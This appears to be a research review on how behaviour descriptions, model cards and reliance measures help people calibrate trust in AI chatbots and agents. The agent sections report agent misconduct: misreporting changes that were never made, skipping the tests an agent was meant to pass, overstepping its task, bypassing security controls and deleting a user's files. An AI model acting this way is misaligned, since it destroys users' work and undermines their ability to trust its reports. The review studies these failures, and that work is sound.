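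In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3 8B was asked how many ways there are to choose three playing cards of different suits. It answered 13 × 12 × 11 = 1,716, but the right answer is 4 × 13³ = 8,788. According to the model's card, which was written without using this question, Llama "struggles with combinatorial concepts", so someone who had read it would have had good reason to check the answer. But Yang and colleagues selected this example. A better test might measure how often people with a card can predict which answers will be wrong, which the paper didn't do.

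### How people generalise from a few answers

For many questions, users will have no card and will judge the chatbot by answers they have already seen. They seem to be poor at this. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris et al., 2025) cites a test in which people were only marginally better than guessing at predicting GPT-4's performance.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalisation function" for how people infer a model's performance on new questions from the answers they have seen. In one of their examples, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user has 100 questions of each of the three types. If the user correctly concludes that the first model can only do arithmetic, they give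 it just the 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. If the user sees the second model solve a multivariable problem and concludes that it can do any maths, they give it all 300 questions, and it gets 100 wrong. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question, but its error rate in use is 33% instead of zero.

The researchers measured the function by asking people on Prolific how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. The participants then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. This produced 18,972 examples based on 79 kinds of test question. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs that were likely to change it. They also trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change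 their estimates. It predicted that people would do so more often after seeing a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

The researchers then compared these expectations with the real performance of eight models. For each pair of questions, the score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the person's estimate that it would be right, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. With α = 1, mistakes in either direction count equally, which suits someone who will use the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With α = 99, the score suits someone who needs to be 99% sure. After rescaling to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 had the highest score at the 50% level (0.569) and the lowest at the 99% level (0.379). Alpaca, a small model, went from last place to first, with 0.466 and 0.392.

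Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence for this ranking is weak, because the 0.013 gap in scores comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and could easily be chance. The estimates of what people would think also came from BERT, and the survey never named the model. The scores do show that people's doubts matched the errors poorly. At the 99% level, the score is close to the average doubt about questions the model got wrong, and it was below 0.4 for all eight models. People would therefore have given these wrong answers about a 60% chance of being right.

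People seem to make these mistakes partly because they judge an AI system as they would a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, used 414 school maths problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, though their expectations fell with difficulty about half as steeply as they did for a human test-taker. A failure on an easy problem also lowered their expectations more than a failure on a hard one. That inference makes sense for a person, since someone who can't add is unlikely to manage calculus.

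In a second experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants settled on this policy, compared with 73% when the researchers presented the AI as a "black box".

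The report cards call the model a "student" that has an "understanding" of physics, which could encourage readers to assume it has a student's other abilities too. No one has compared this wording with plainer wording, such as "right on most questions about motion".

Another experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expect an AI's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. A model's performance may also vary widely within a single subject. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) had language models predict missing entries in 31 tables of data on subjects such as medicine and finance. Differences between the tables explained only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's performance, and differences between tasks within the same table explained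 the rest. The share explained by differences between tables rose to 53% once the researchers allowed for how predictable each entry was. A description such as "good with medical data" can therefore be accurate on average but unreliable for predicting how the model will do on a particular question.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected people to lose more confidence in a tool that failed on easy tasks than in one that failed on hard tasks. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

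Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids responded weakly to the number of errors, since a chance to use the tool would be worth 45, 35 or 25 cents if it kept failing at the rate people had seen. People bid 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.16). However, participants had to write the request themselves and may have doubted their own skill.

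The result only partly conflicts with Dreyfuss and Raux, since errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI significantly more than errors on hard ones. The errors also followed an obvious pattern, and participants saw a summary of them before bidding. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unusual pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. However, the average bid over all diagrams doesn't show whether people who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid less for simple ones, as good reliance would require. The researchers propose a follow-up study that gives some participants explicit information about the error pattern, which would directly test a behaviour description.

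### Asking the model about itself

If a model could predict where it would fail, it could describe its weaknesses to users on any subject. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested such predictions on coding. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their probability of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks before any attempt, and had them do the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate.

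Like confidence scores, such estimates help users choose between tasks only if they are higher for tasks the model will get right than for tasks it will get wrong. Most of the models distinguished the two better than chance, but newer and larger ones were generally no better at it. The Claude models were an exception. From one model to the next, they became less overconfident and better at distinguishing the tasks.

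The researchers also offered each model nine tasks in a row as paid contracts that earned a dollar for a success and lost a dollar for a failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. The models could see their previous results, but all of them kept predicting success more than half of the time. Some still made better decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to turn down about half of the contracts and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Overconfidence also persisted on longer, multi-step tasks.

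In the short-task experiments, Barkan and colleagues turned off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. Models that reason first might judge themselves more accurately, although they had no advantage on the longer tasks.

Estimates for single tasks also fall short of a description. Ren and colleagues came closer by describing a whole prediction task to a model and asking it to rate its own skill. These ratings were a less reliable guide to its performance than statistics calculated from its predictions on unlabelled data, so a developer would learn more by running the model on such data.

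Newer work suggests that the usefulness of a model's self-assessment depends on what it is asked. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models' reports of how much effort a task needs, and of their ability to do it, predicted right answers better than their stated confidence did. The advantage was largest on harder tasks and for open-source models. According to *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on models' knowledge of themselves, small models are overconfident on most tasks and larger ones mainly on difficult tasks, where users most need a warning.

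Separate software can also predict a model's errors. Pacchiardi and colleagues set up a public comparison of such predictors, which learn from a model's past results and estimate its chance of success on a new question before it answers. They measure how many questions remain after the user rejects enough of them to keep the error rate to a set level, such as 5%. With a predictor, users don't have to match a description to a case, but they get a score without learning any general rule.

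Researchers can also try to predict a model's behaviour from its internal activity. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tried this with people writing instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. They recorded the model's activity under opposite instructions, such as to be compassionate or to be detached, and used the difference as a direction for that trait. Their software then measured how far a user's instructions shifted the model's activity in each direction, and displayed the results as a circular chart before the user started chatting.

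Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, as measured against the model's internal activity rather than the chatbot's conduct in conversation. The chart didn't change how people revised their instructions, but it raised their trust in the chatbot, which isn't clearly a good result when the chart includes traits such as toxicity and flattery. The chart showed trait scores, and no study appears to have given users written descriptions drawn from a model's internal activity.

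### What providers publish

The closest thing to a behaviour description that most providers publish is a model card, which describes a model's uses, performance, biases and limitations. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also publish system cards for their major models. These focus on safety tests and benchmark scores, and some are more than a hundred pages long. They are useful to researchers and other developers, but they offer little help to someone deciding whether to check an answer about tax.

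One person interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) said that a standard model card might serve an engineer well but might not serve the engineer's client. Another compared the cards to "a summary of an academic paper", and a third wondered how many people would read so much in advance. The cards are also often incomplete. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which found that developers tended to fill in the training details and neglect the evaluations.

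A few studies have tested such documents on people without technical training. Bogucka and colleagues describe a study by Bracamonte and others in which non-experts found a long model card harder to understand than a short one. But the short card made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy, so a provider that wants its AI to seem trustworthy has some reason to prefer the long one.

Bogucka and colleagues ran a larger test with 235 people, including AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public. Participants read either a full report on the risks and benefits of a proposed AI system or a card summarising them, then wrote an email for or against the system. In all three groups, those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. Neither study measured whether readers could predict the system's errors or made better decisions using its answers. No published study appears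 to have tested this with a chatbot's system card.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirement until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

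Providers must give this information to deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, such as an employer that screens job applicants with a high-risk system. A private person who asks a chatbot about a tax form would not receive it. The article requires the instructions to be clear and comprehensible, but it doesn't require providers to test whether reading them helps people rely on the system more wisely.

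## Descriptions for people who hand whole tasks to AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file editor. Someone who hands a whole task to an agent has to decide whether to rely on it before seeing any output, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a tax form can read the answer before deciding whether to use it. Workers in the 2021 question-answering experiment also chose without seeing the AI's answer, but each choice covered only one question. Asking the agent how well it will do is little help, because models tend to overestimate their chances of success.

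Errors can also build up without the user seeing them. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) points out that a user who gives a chatbot an unclear request may have to send another message, whereas an agent can act on such a request for many steps and do something irreversible before the user notices. A user who wants to be sure of the result may have to check every step, which can take as long as doing the task themselves.

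When an agent does a whole task, its side effects also matter, not only its accuracy. An agent asked to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. An accuracy figure for page numbering would not have revealed this risk, but a sentence about what the agent sometimes does to other files might have persuaded the professor to make a copy first.

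### Cues shown before the task starts

Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes giving users information about reliability before the work begins. It comes from the votes on Chatbot Arena, in which people pick the better of two models' answers to a prompt or declare a tie. Software sorts the prompts into 30 clusters of similar requests, which serve as task types, and can label each with typical keywords. Within each type, it calculates

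win rate of a model = comparisons the model won ÷ all comparisons it took part in

tie rate = ties ÷ all comparisons.

Gu uses the win rate to measure capability and the tie rate to warn that the task is ambiguous or that models disagree about it.

When a user enters a request, the system shows the task type it has assigned to the request and why, and the user can correct it. The system then selects the model with the highest win rate for that type. If the tie rate exceeds a set threshold, it adds a safeguard, such as a clarifying question, a step-by-step plan or a second model that checks the first one's work. Before the work starts, the system shows the user the reasons for these choices, including both rates. It also keeps a log so that people can later trace what went wrong.

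Software therefore matches descriptions to cases, a problem Stringham and colleagues left open, and the user only has to check the matches.

Win rates and tie rates are a poor guide to whether a task will succeed. A win rate compares a model with other models. If one model completes 30% of legal research tasks properly and its rivals complete 10%, it will probably win most of the votes but still fail on 70% of the tasks. The tie rate is hard to interpret because people may declare a tie when both answers are good or when both are bad, so an easy type of task could trigger the safeguards. Gu acknowledges that the tie rate doesn't measure true difficulty.

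The votes also concern single answers that people could read in full, so they don't measure whether a model changes the wrong file or loses track of a long job. Gu wants the system to disclose a model's limitations so that high scores don't lead to over-reliance, but users can't learn those limitations from either rate.

Gu tested only whether the task types help software predict other things in the voting data, and ran no user study. Software given the identities of the two models and data on their answers predicted the result of a comparison 54.1% of the time, and adding the task type raised this to 54.8%. Task types also reduced the error in predicting a prompt's difficulty on a 1-to-10 scale from about 1.60 points to 1.57. Both gains are tiny, and nobody knows whether people who see these cues delegate any better.

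### What a description would have to cover

Reports from people who use agents are a more direct source. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight communities that discuss AI agents and language models. They used a language model to identify 4,367 posts in which an agent had carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect. These posts described 6,623 separate failures, which they sorted into 23 categories and seven groups.

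| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Keeps running without making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | Reports a change it never made |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Does work outside the task |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Sounds more certain than it should |
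| Exposing information | 2.5% | Reveals customers' names |
| Gaming the measure of success | 1.9% | Skips the tests it was supposed to make pass |

The researchers left out cases where an agent lacked the ability to do the task, such as failing to solve a coding problem. The list therefore shows what a description needs to cover besides accuracy, but not whether the problems on it cause more trouble than lack of ability does. The shares are also not failure rates, since many posts came from coding communities and people tend to post about unusual or annoying experiences.

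Users are unlikely to read a description with 23 parts, so a developer has to choose which to include. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users short scenarios, each illustrating one category of failure, and every user rated five categories. Users generally rated the more serious failures as harder to notice (the rank correlation was −0.61). Bypassing a security control had the highest average rating for seriousness. Only 5 of 17 people said they had experienced it, though others may have without noticing. By comparison, 15 of 17 said an agent had given in to them against the evidence. Users need warnings most for serious failures they can't see, and less for an agent giving in to them, which they will notice anyway.

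A developer can't find all of these failures just by asking users what has gone wrong. When the researchers asked participants to recall a failure before showing them any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. How often participants recalled a category was unrelated to how many later recognised it from their own experience.

The survey also suggests what advice a description should include. Participants mostly proposed changing their instructions, restricting what the agent may do, or checking its work. They tended to choose restrictions for agents that overstep and checks for agents that misreport. A description such as "Sometimes edits files you didn't mention" is therefore more useful when paired with advice to give the agent access to only one folder.

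The taxonomy doesn't show how often a given agent fails. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this for one kind of failure, damage to documents. The researchers had 19 language models edit real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each edit came with a second instruction to undo it. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into one file per expense category and, in a fresh session, merged the files back into one ledger in date order. If the model does both steps perfectly, the result matches the original, so the researchers needed no answer key. They ran ten such pairs in a row, for a total of 20 interactions, and scored how closely the final document matched the original.

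Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9%, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1% and GPT 5.4 71.5%, so their average loss was about 25%. The average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Python code was the only field in which most models scored at least 98%.

About 80% of the damage to documents came from a few large failures, each a drop of at least ten points in a single pair of edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such failure in 38% of its runs. "Makes at least one serious error in about four long jobs out of ten" would therefore describe it better than "loses 25% of your document", which wrongly suggests that the damage is spread evenly. The first description would also help users look for a large error rather than scattered small ones.

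The benchmark also shows some risk factors that users can see before they delegate a task. One is the length of the job, since only 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had a serious failure within the first two interactions. Another is the size of the document. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) and 60% on those of about 10,000. The kind of edit also matters, as GPT 5.2 did worse at splitting, merging or classifying material than at making local changes to the text.

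A short trial can mislead users about how an agent will handle a long job, and it can also mislead developers who base a description on it. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two interactions, but 48% and 64% after 20.

These results come from a simulation in which nobody looked at the document between edits. In the main test, the models rewrote documents without tools. Four GPT models did somewhat worse when Laban and colleagues gave them basic tools for handling files and running code, though a more carefully built agent might do better. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in the study, and nobody appears to have published the newer models' scores on this benchmark. The score rose from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, so the newest models probably do less damage. A description that still gave the 25% figure would be out of date.

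### What people believe without a description

People who receive no description have to learn from experience, which is difficult with agents. Shome and colleagues watched 31 people use an agent for the first time, either OpenAI's Operator or Manus. Each did two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides. Participants didn't know what the agents could do or how much detail to give them, so they formed their beliefs from what happened as they used them. Some thought the first prompt had to be perfect. Others were surprised by how much the agent did with a brief request.

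Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, and many people who used Operator didn't realise anything had gone wrong. Operator often froze without an error message when a website blocked it. Participants blamed the website, their own computer's security settings or themselves. A user who doesn't notice a failure, or blames something else for it, learns nothing about the agent from it. The tasks were deliberately simple and all the participants were beginners, so experienced users may do better.

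Even with clear feedback, people are slow to change their minds. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one AI assistant for three tasks. Its scripted answers were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Each task had ten questions, and participants either answered each one themselves or let the AI answer. After each question, they saw the right answer and estimated the AI's chance of getting the next one right.

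Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate the correct size of each change, based on what participants had said about how a right or wrong answer would affect their belief. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from nine earlier answers. If the next answer is wrong, the estimate should fall by 0.7/(9 + 1), or seven percentage points, to 63%. A typical participant would lower it by only three or four points.

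Participants also carried beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Those whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues compare this with a rational user who starts afresh each time. That standard seems too strict, because one system's abilities may well be correlated and participants couldn't have known that these weren't. But someone who had just seen the assistant do well on pictures would still tend to expect too much of it on grammar, and participants were more likely to let the AI answer when they believed it was accurate. A description of the AI's success rate on each task could correct the belief before the first decision, although the experiment didn't include one.

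People may not be more careful with riskier tasks. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 students who could use an AI assistant to manage posts and user accounts on a website built for the study. The students sent the assistant about as many messages for tasks that involved deleting something as for tasks that only involved reading. Differences between students, regardless of the task, accounted for about half of the variation in use. Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive because a count of messages doesn't show how carefully someone used the assistant.

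### A description for a spreadsheet agent

No study appears to have tested written behaviour descriptions with people who delegate to agents, so this example of what writing one would involve is invented. Suppose a charity's treasurer wants an agent to split a year of expenses into one sheet per project. The developer could warn that "complex workbooks may contain errors, so please check important results". The warning is probably true, but the treasurer can't tell whether the workbook counts as complex or what to check.

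Suppose the developer then tests the agent on 100 jobs that involve splitting or merging large sheets, and finds serious errors in 20. A better description might read:

"When this agent splits or merges sheets with more than 500 rows, about one job in five ends with wrong or missing amounts. It's safer to give it a copy of the file and compare the number of rows and the total with the original yourself than to rely on its report that they match."

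Cabrera and colleagues say a description must be actionable, simple and significant. This one is actionable because the treasurer knows the number of rows and the kind of job before handing anything over. The copy also protects the original if the agent does something nobody asked for.

The advice on checking may be as useful to the treasurer as the failure rate. Suppose the job takes 60 minutes by hand. With the agent, the treasurer spends five minutes on the request, five on comparing totals and, one time in five, 60 on redoing the work. That averages 5 + 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 minutes. If the treasurer had to read every row to find errors, which might take 50 minutes, the average would be 5 + 50 + 12 = 67 minutes, and the treasurer would finish sooner by hand.

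However, comparing totals won't reveal an expense on the wrong project's sheet, because no money is missing. Testing the agent with Laban and colleagues' method could also miss this error, since merging the sheets again may put the misplaced row back where it started. To catch it, the developer would have to compare some of the split sheets with correct ones. If misplaced rows were common, the description would also need to tell users to check a few rows on each sheet.

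The description is fairly simple, with one kind of job, one size limit and one check. The 500-row limit simplifies a risk that probably rises gradually with size. The description would no longer be simple if the developer added a sentence for every other failure. The developer could instead show it only when someone asks the agent to split or merge sheets, as Gu's system could do with its task types, and write separate warnings for other jobs.

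It is also significant, because an error in one job out of five could put false figures in a charity's accounts. A note that the agent sometimes changes the font would not be significant. With 100 test jobs, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 28%, so the developer can't be more precise than "about one in five". The rate will change when a new model replaces the old one, but recent models still find spreadsheets hard. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a version of Gemini 4 got the best score on a test of reasoning across professional workbooks, at 43.1%. That test measures whether answers are right, so the developer would still need to repeat the 100 jobs to learn how often the new model damages a file.

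## Whether descriptions calibrate trust, and how that is measured

Suppose the charity's treasurer reads the description of the spreadsheet agent and starts comparing totals. Whether this counts as better-calibrated trust depends on the measure. Researchers could ask the treasurer to rate the agent's trustworthiness, or count how often the treasurer accepts its work. They could also count acceptances of good and bad work separately, or ask the treasurer to predict which jobs will go wrong. A description can change some of these measures without changing others.

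### Four measures

Trust ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Participants rate how much they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI", often on a seven-point scale. But a rating of the whole system can miss changes in how people see particular answers, which may be why Cabrera and colleagues found no difference in trust ratings.

Yin and colleagues measured overall reliance as the share of answers on which people agreed with the system or switched to its answer. This measures how much people rely on the system, but not whether they should.

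The split measures count right and wrong AI answers separately. In their simplest form,

over-reliance = wrong AI answers that the person ends up giving ÷ all wrong AI answers

under-reliance = right AI answers that the person rejects ÷ all right AI answers.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that these formulas include cases where the person had already reached the AI's answer alone. Someone who wrongly judges a review to be genuine, and then sees the AI make the same mistake, hasn't been misled by it. They therefore ask for an answer before showing the AI's, and count only the cases where one of the two is right and the other wrong:

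relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to a right AI answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI wrong.

A perfect user would score 100% on both. In the earlier formula for team accuracy, RAIR is u and RSR is 1 − v.

Schemmer and colleagues measured RAIR and RSR in 200 people who judged hotel reviews, half of whom saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI most. RAIR was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it (p = 0.05), while RSR hardly differed (71.9% and 69.5%). Average trust was also similar, at 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in RAIR.

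The fourth measure is error prediction, in which people say beforehand whether the AI will be right. Stringham and colleagues used a version of it. Error prediction doesn't show whether people act on what they know.

### One hundred decisions

An invented example shows how far the four measures can diverge. Two people judge whether the same 100 hotel reviews are genuine or fake, with help from the same AI. Only the second person has read that the AI is "often wrong on reviews of under 50 words".

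Each person's first answers are right on 70 of the 100 reviews. The AI is right on 80: 8 of the 20 short reviews and 72 of the 80 longer ones. Each person agrees with the AI on 60 reviews, and both are right on 55 of them. They disagree on the other 40, where the AI is right on 25 and the person on 15.

Both people switch to the AI's answer in 25 of the 40 disagreements, but they choose different ones. The first switches on 6 of the 10 disagreements about short reviews and 19 of the 30 about longer ones. The second switches on 2 of the 10 and 23 of the 30.

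| Measure | Without the description | With the description |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 5 out of 7 | 5 out of 7 |
| Switched when they disagreed | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Over-reliance | 14 of 20 (70%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Under-reliance | 9 of 80 (11%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| RAIR | 16 of 25 (64%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| RSR | 6 of 15 (40%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| AI errors predicted | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
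| All predictions right | 80 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Final accuracy | 77% | 83% |

The description raised accuracy from below the AI's own 80% to above it, although it looks useless on the first two rows. Error prediction also needs to be scored separately for the reviews the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. The first person expects the AI to be right every time and is correct about 80 reviews. The second expects it to fail on every short review and is correct about 84, a gain of only four points, even though this person foresaw 12 of the 20 errors and the first person foresaw none.

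The measures can also make a bad description look good. Suppose a vague warning makes a third person wary of everything the AI does. They rate trust at 3 and switch in only 16 disagreements, 10 where the AI is right and 6 where it is wrong. Over-reliance is 55% and RSR is 60%, the same as for the second person. But RAIR falls to 40% and final accuracy to 74%, the worst of the three.

### Too little reliance, or reliance in the wrong places

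Even RAIR and RSR depend on how each choice turned out, so a sensible choice can lower them. In the example, the AI is right in 24 of the 30 disagreements about longer reviews. Someone who knows only the length of a review should follow the AI in all 30, and will adopt six wrong answers. Their RSR would be 60%, which looks like over-reliance, although nobody with the same information could do better.

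Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The framework uses four scores:

- R₀ is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall. Here it is the AI's 80.
- R is the ideal decision-maker's score. Following the AI on longer reviews and ignoring it on short ones gives 72 + 16 = 88.
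- Rₘ is the best possible score with the number of switches the person really made. The best use of 25 switches is to make them all on longer reviews, which gives 85.
- B is the person's actual score, 77 or 83.

The shortfall from R then has two parts, each expressed as a share of what the ideal decision-maker gains by combining person and AI:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀).

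Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 75% of disagreements and our two people do so in 62.5%, so both have a reliance loss of 3/8, or 0.375. The description was meant to reduce discrimination loss, and it does so by three quarters, from 8/8 = 1 to 2/8 = 0.25. An accuracy figure might reduce the reliance loss by persuading both people to follow the AI more often.

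R is harder to calculate when people read the reviews, because the text may contain clues that length doesn't provide. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate a range for R. They get the upper end by treating every case as unique, which in effect lets the ideal decision-maker know the answers, and the lower end by grouping similar cases.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to a 2021 experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations had not improved the results, and the original researchers suspected over-reliance. The re-analysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main figures use the upper estimate, which exaggerates this discrimination loss, though Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held with the lower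 one. They suggest giving users information that separates the cases where the AI is likely to succeed from those where it is likely to fail, which is the purpose of a behaviour description.

The framework can also show that an experiment left little room to improve on the AI alone. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, the ideal decision-maker did only slightly better than the AI, so no description could have produced much complementarity.

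### What researchers measure in practice

Most research on appropriate reliance now splits its results in some way, but there is no standard set of measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 peer-reviewed experiments published since 2018. Sixteen reported final accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 RAIR, 9 RSR and 8 under-reliance. Twenty also collected ratings, such as confidence or trust. They do not describe error prediction as a common measure. The review left out experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the wider field probably splits its results less often.

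More of these studies reported over-reliance than under-reliance. This matters for research on warnings because measuring only over-reliance would give the wary third person as good a score as the second.

Combined scores for appropriate reliance can also mislead, because if an AI is usually right, the score can rise just because people follow it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. People correctly overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without.

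*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows why both RAIR and RSR need to be measured. Example-based explanations led to higher RAIR than feature-based explanations, but to lower RSR than no explanation, so researchers who reported only RAIR would have recommended the example-based ones.

The main experiments on behaviour descriptions are hard to compare because they used different measures. Cabrera and colleagues reported accuracy and trust ratings. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues reported accuracy and button presses. Stringham and colleagues reported whether people said they would use the AI.

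None of these measures suits an agent that works through a long task, because the user doesn't just accept or reject one answer. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) estimate the share of steps that the AI saved the user. The score is (m − n)/m, where n is the number of steps in the recorded work and m is the estimated number the user would have needed without the AI. They tested it on 40 freelance developers building a web application, and gave them either one hour or four because earlier research had found that time pressure increases reliance. The average score was significantly higher with one hour (0.45) than with four (0.31). The share of AI-written code that developers kept was also higher with one hour, but not significantly, and their ratings of mental effort barely differed.

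Developers who offloaded more generally understood their own code less well, but some used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task and scored high on both offloading and understanding, so a high offloading score isn't necessarily bad. To test a description with this measure, researchers would also need to know which steps the agent had got wrong.

### From trust to the next decision

Trust ratings still contain some information about behaviour. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had each participant make 30 decisions. Lay participants answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each decision, participants gave an initial answer, saw a simulated AI's suggestion and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

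The researchers compared each trust rating with what the person did on the next case where they disagreed with the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. So a rise in general trust made doctors reject fewer right diagnoses but accept more wrong ones. A description that changes only general trust would also reduce one of these errors and increase the other.

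The correlation between trust and switching was between 0.80 and 0.95 in the three versions of the study. These figures overstate the link for individuals because the researchers first averaged all decisions made at the same level of trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared individual participants and found a correlation of 0.43 between their trust scores and how often they followed the AI's advice, which means trust accounted for about 18% of the variation.

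Srinivasan and Thomason also varied what the AI showed according to the user's last trust rating. It gave reasons for its answer when trust was low, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was high. Each reduced the error it was meant to reduce, and generally worked better than showing the same kind of reasons every time. The result suggests that warnings about a system's weaknesses might be most useful to people who have just come to trust it, though the study didn't test descriptions of failure patterns. The software also had to ask people to rate their trust after every case, because the researchers couldn't infer it reliably from behaviour.

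### Learning from results

People can also calibrate their reliance without a description if they find out after each decision whether the AI was right. Berger and colleagues re-analysed earlier experiments and found only tentative signs that such feedback helps in general, but a clearer pattern when people also saw explanations. With explanations and feedback, the human-AI combination tended to do better than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = 0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, it did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

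An explanation may give people something to look for, and feedback may let them find out whether it is a good sign. A behaviour description might benefit from feedback in the same way. But the first estimate is based on only 24 of the 370 effect sizes, and no study in the collection assigned some people to receive feedback and others to receive none, so the experiments that gave feedback may have differed in other ways.

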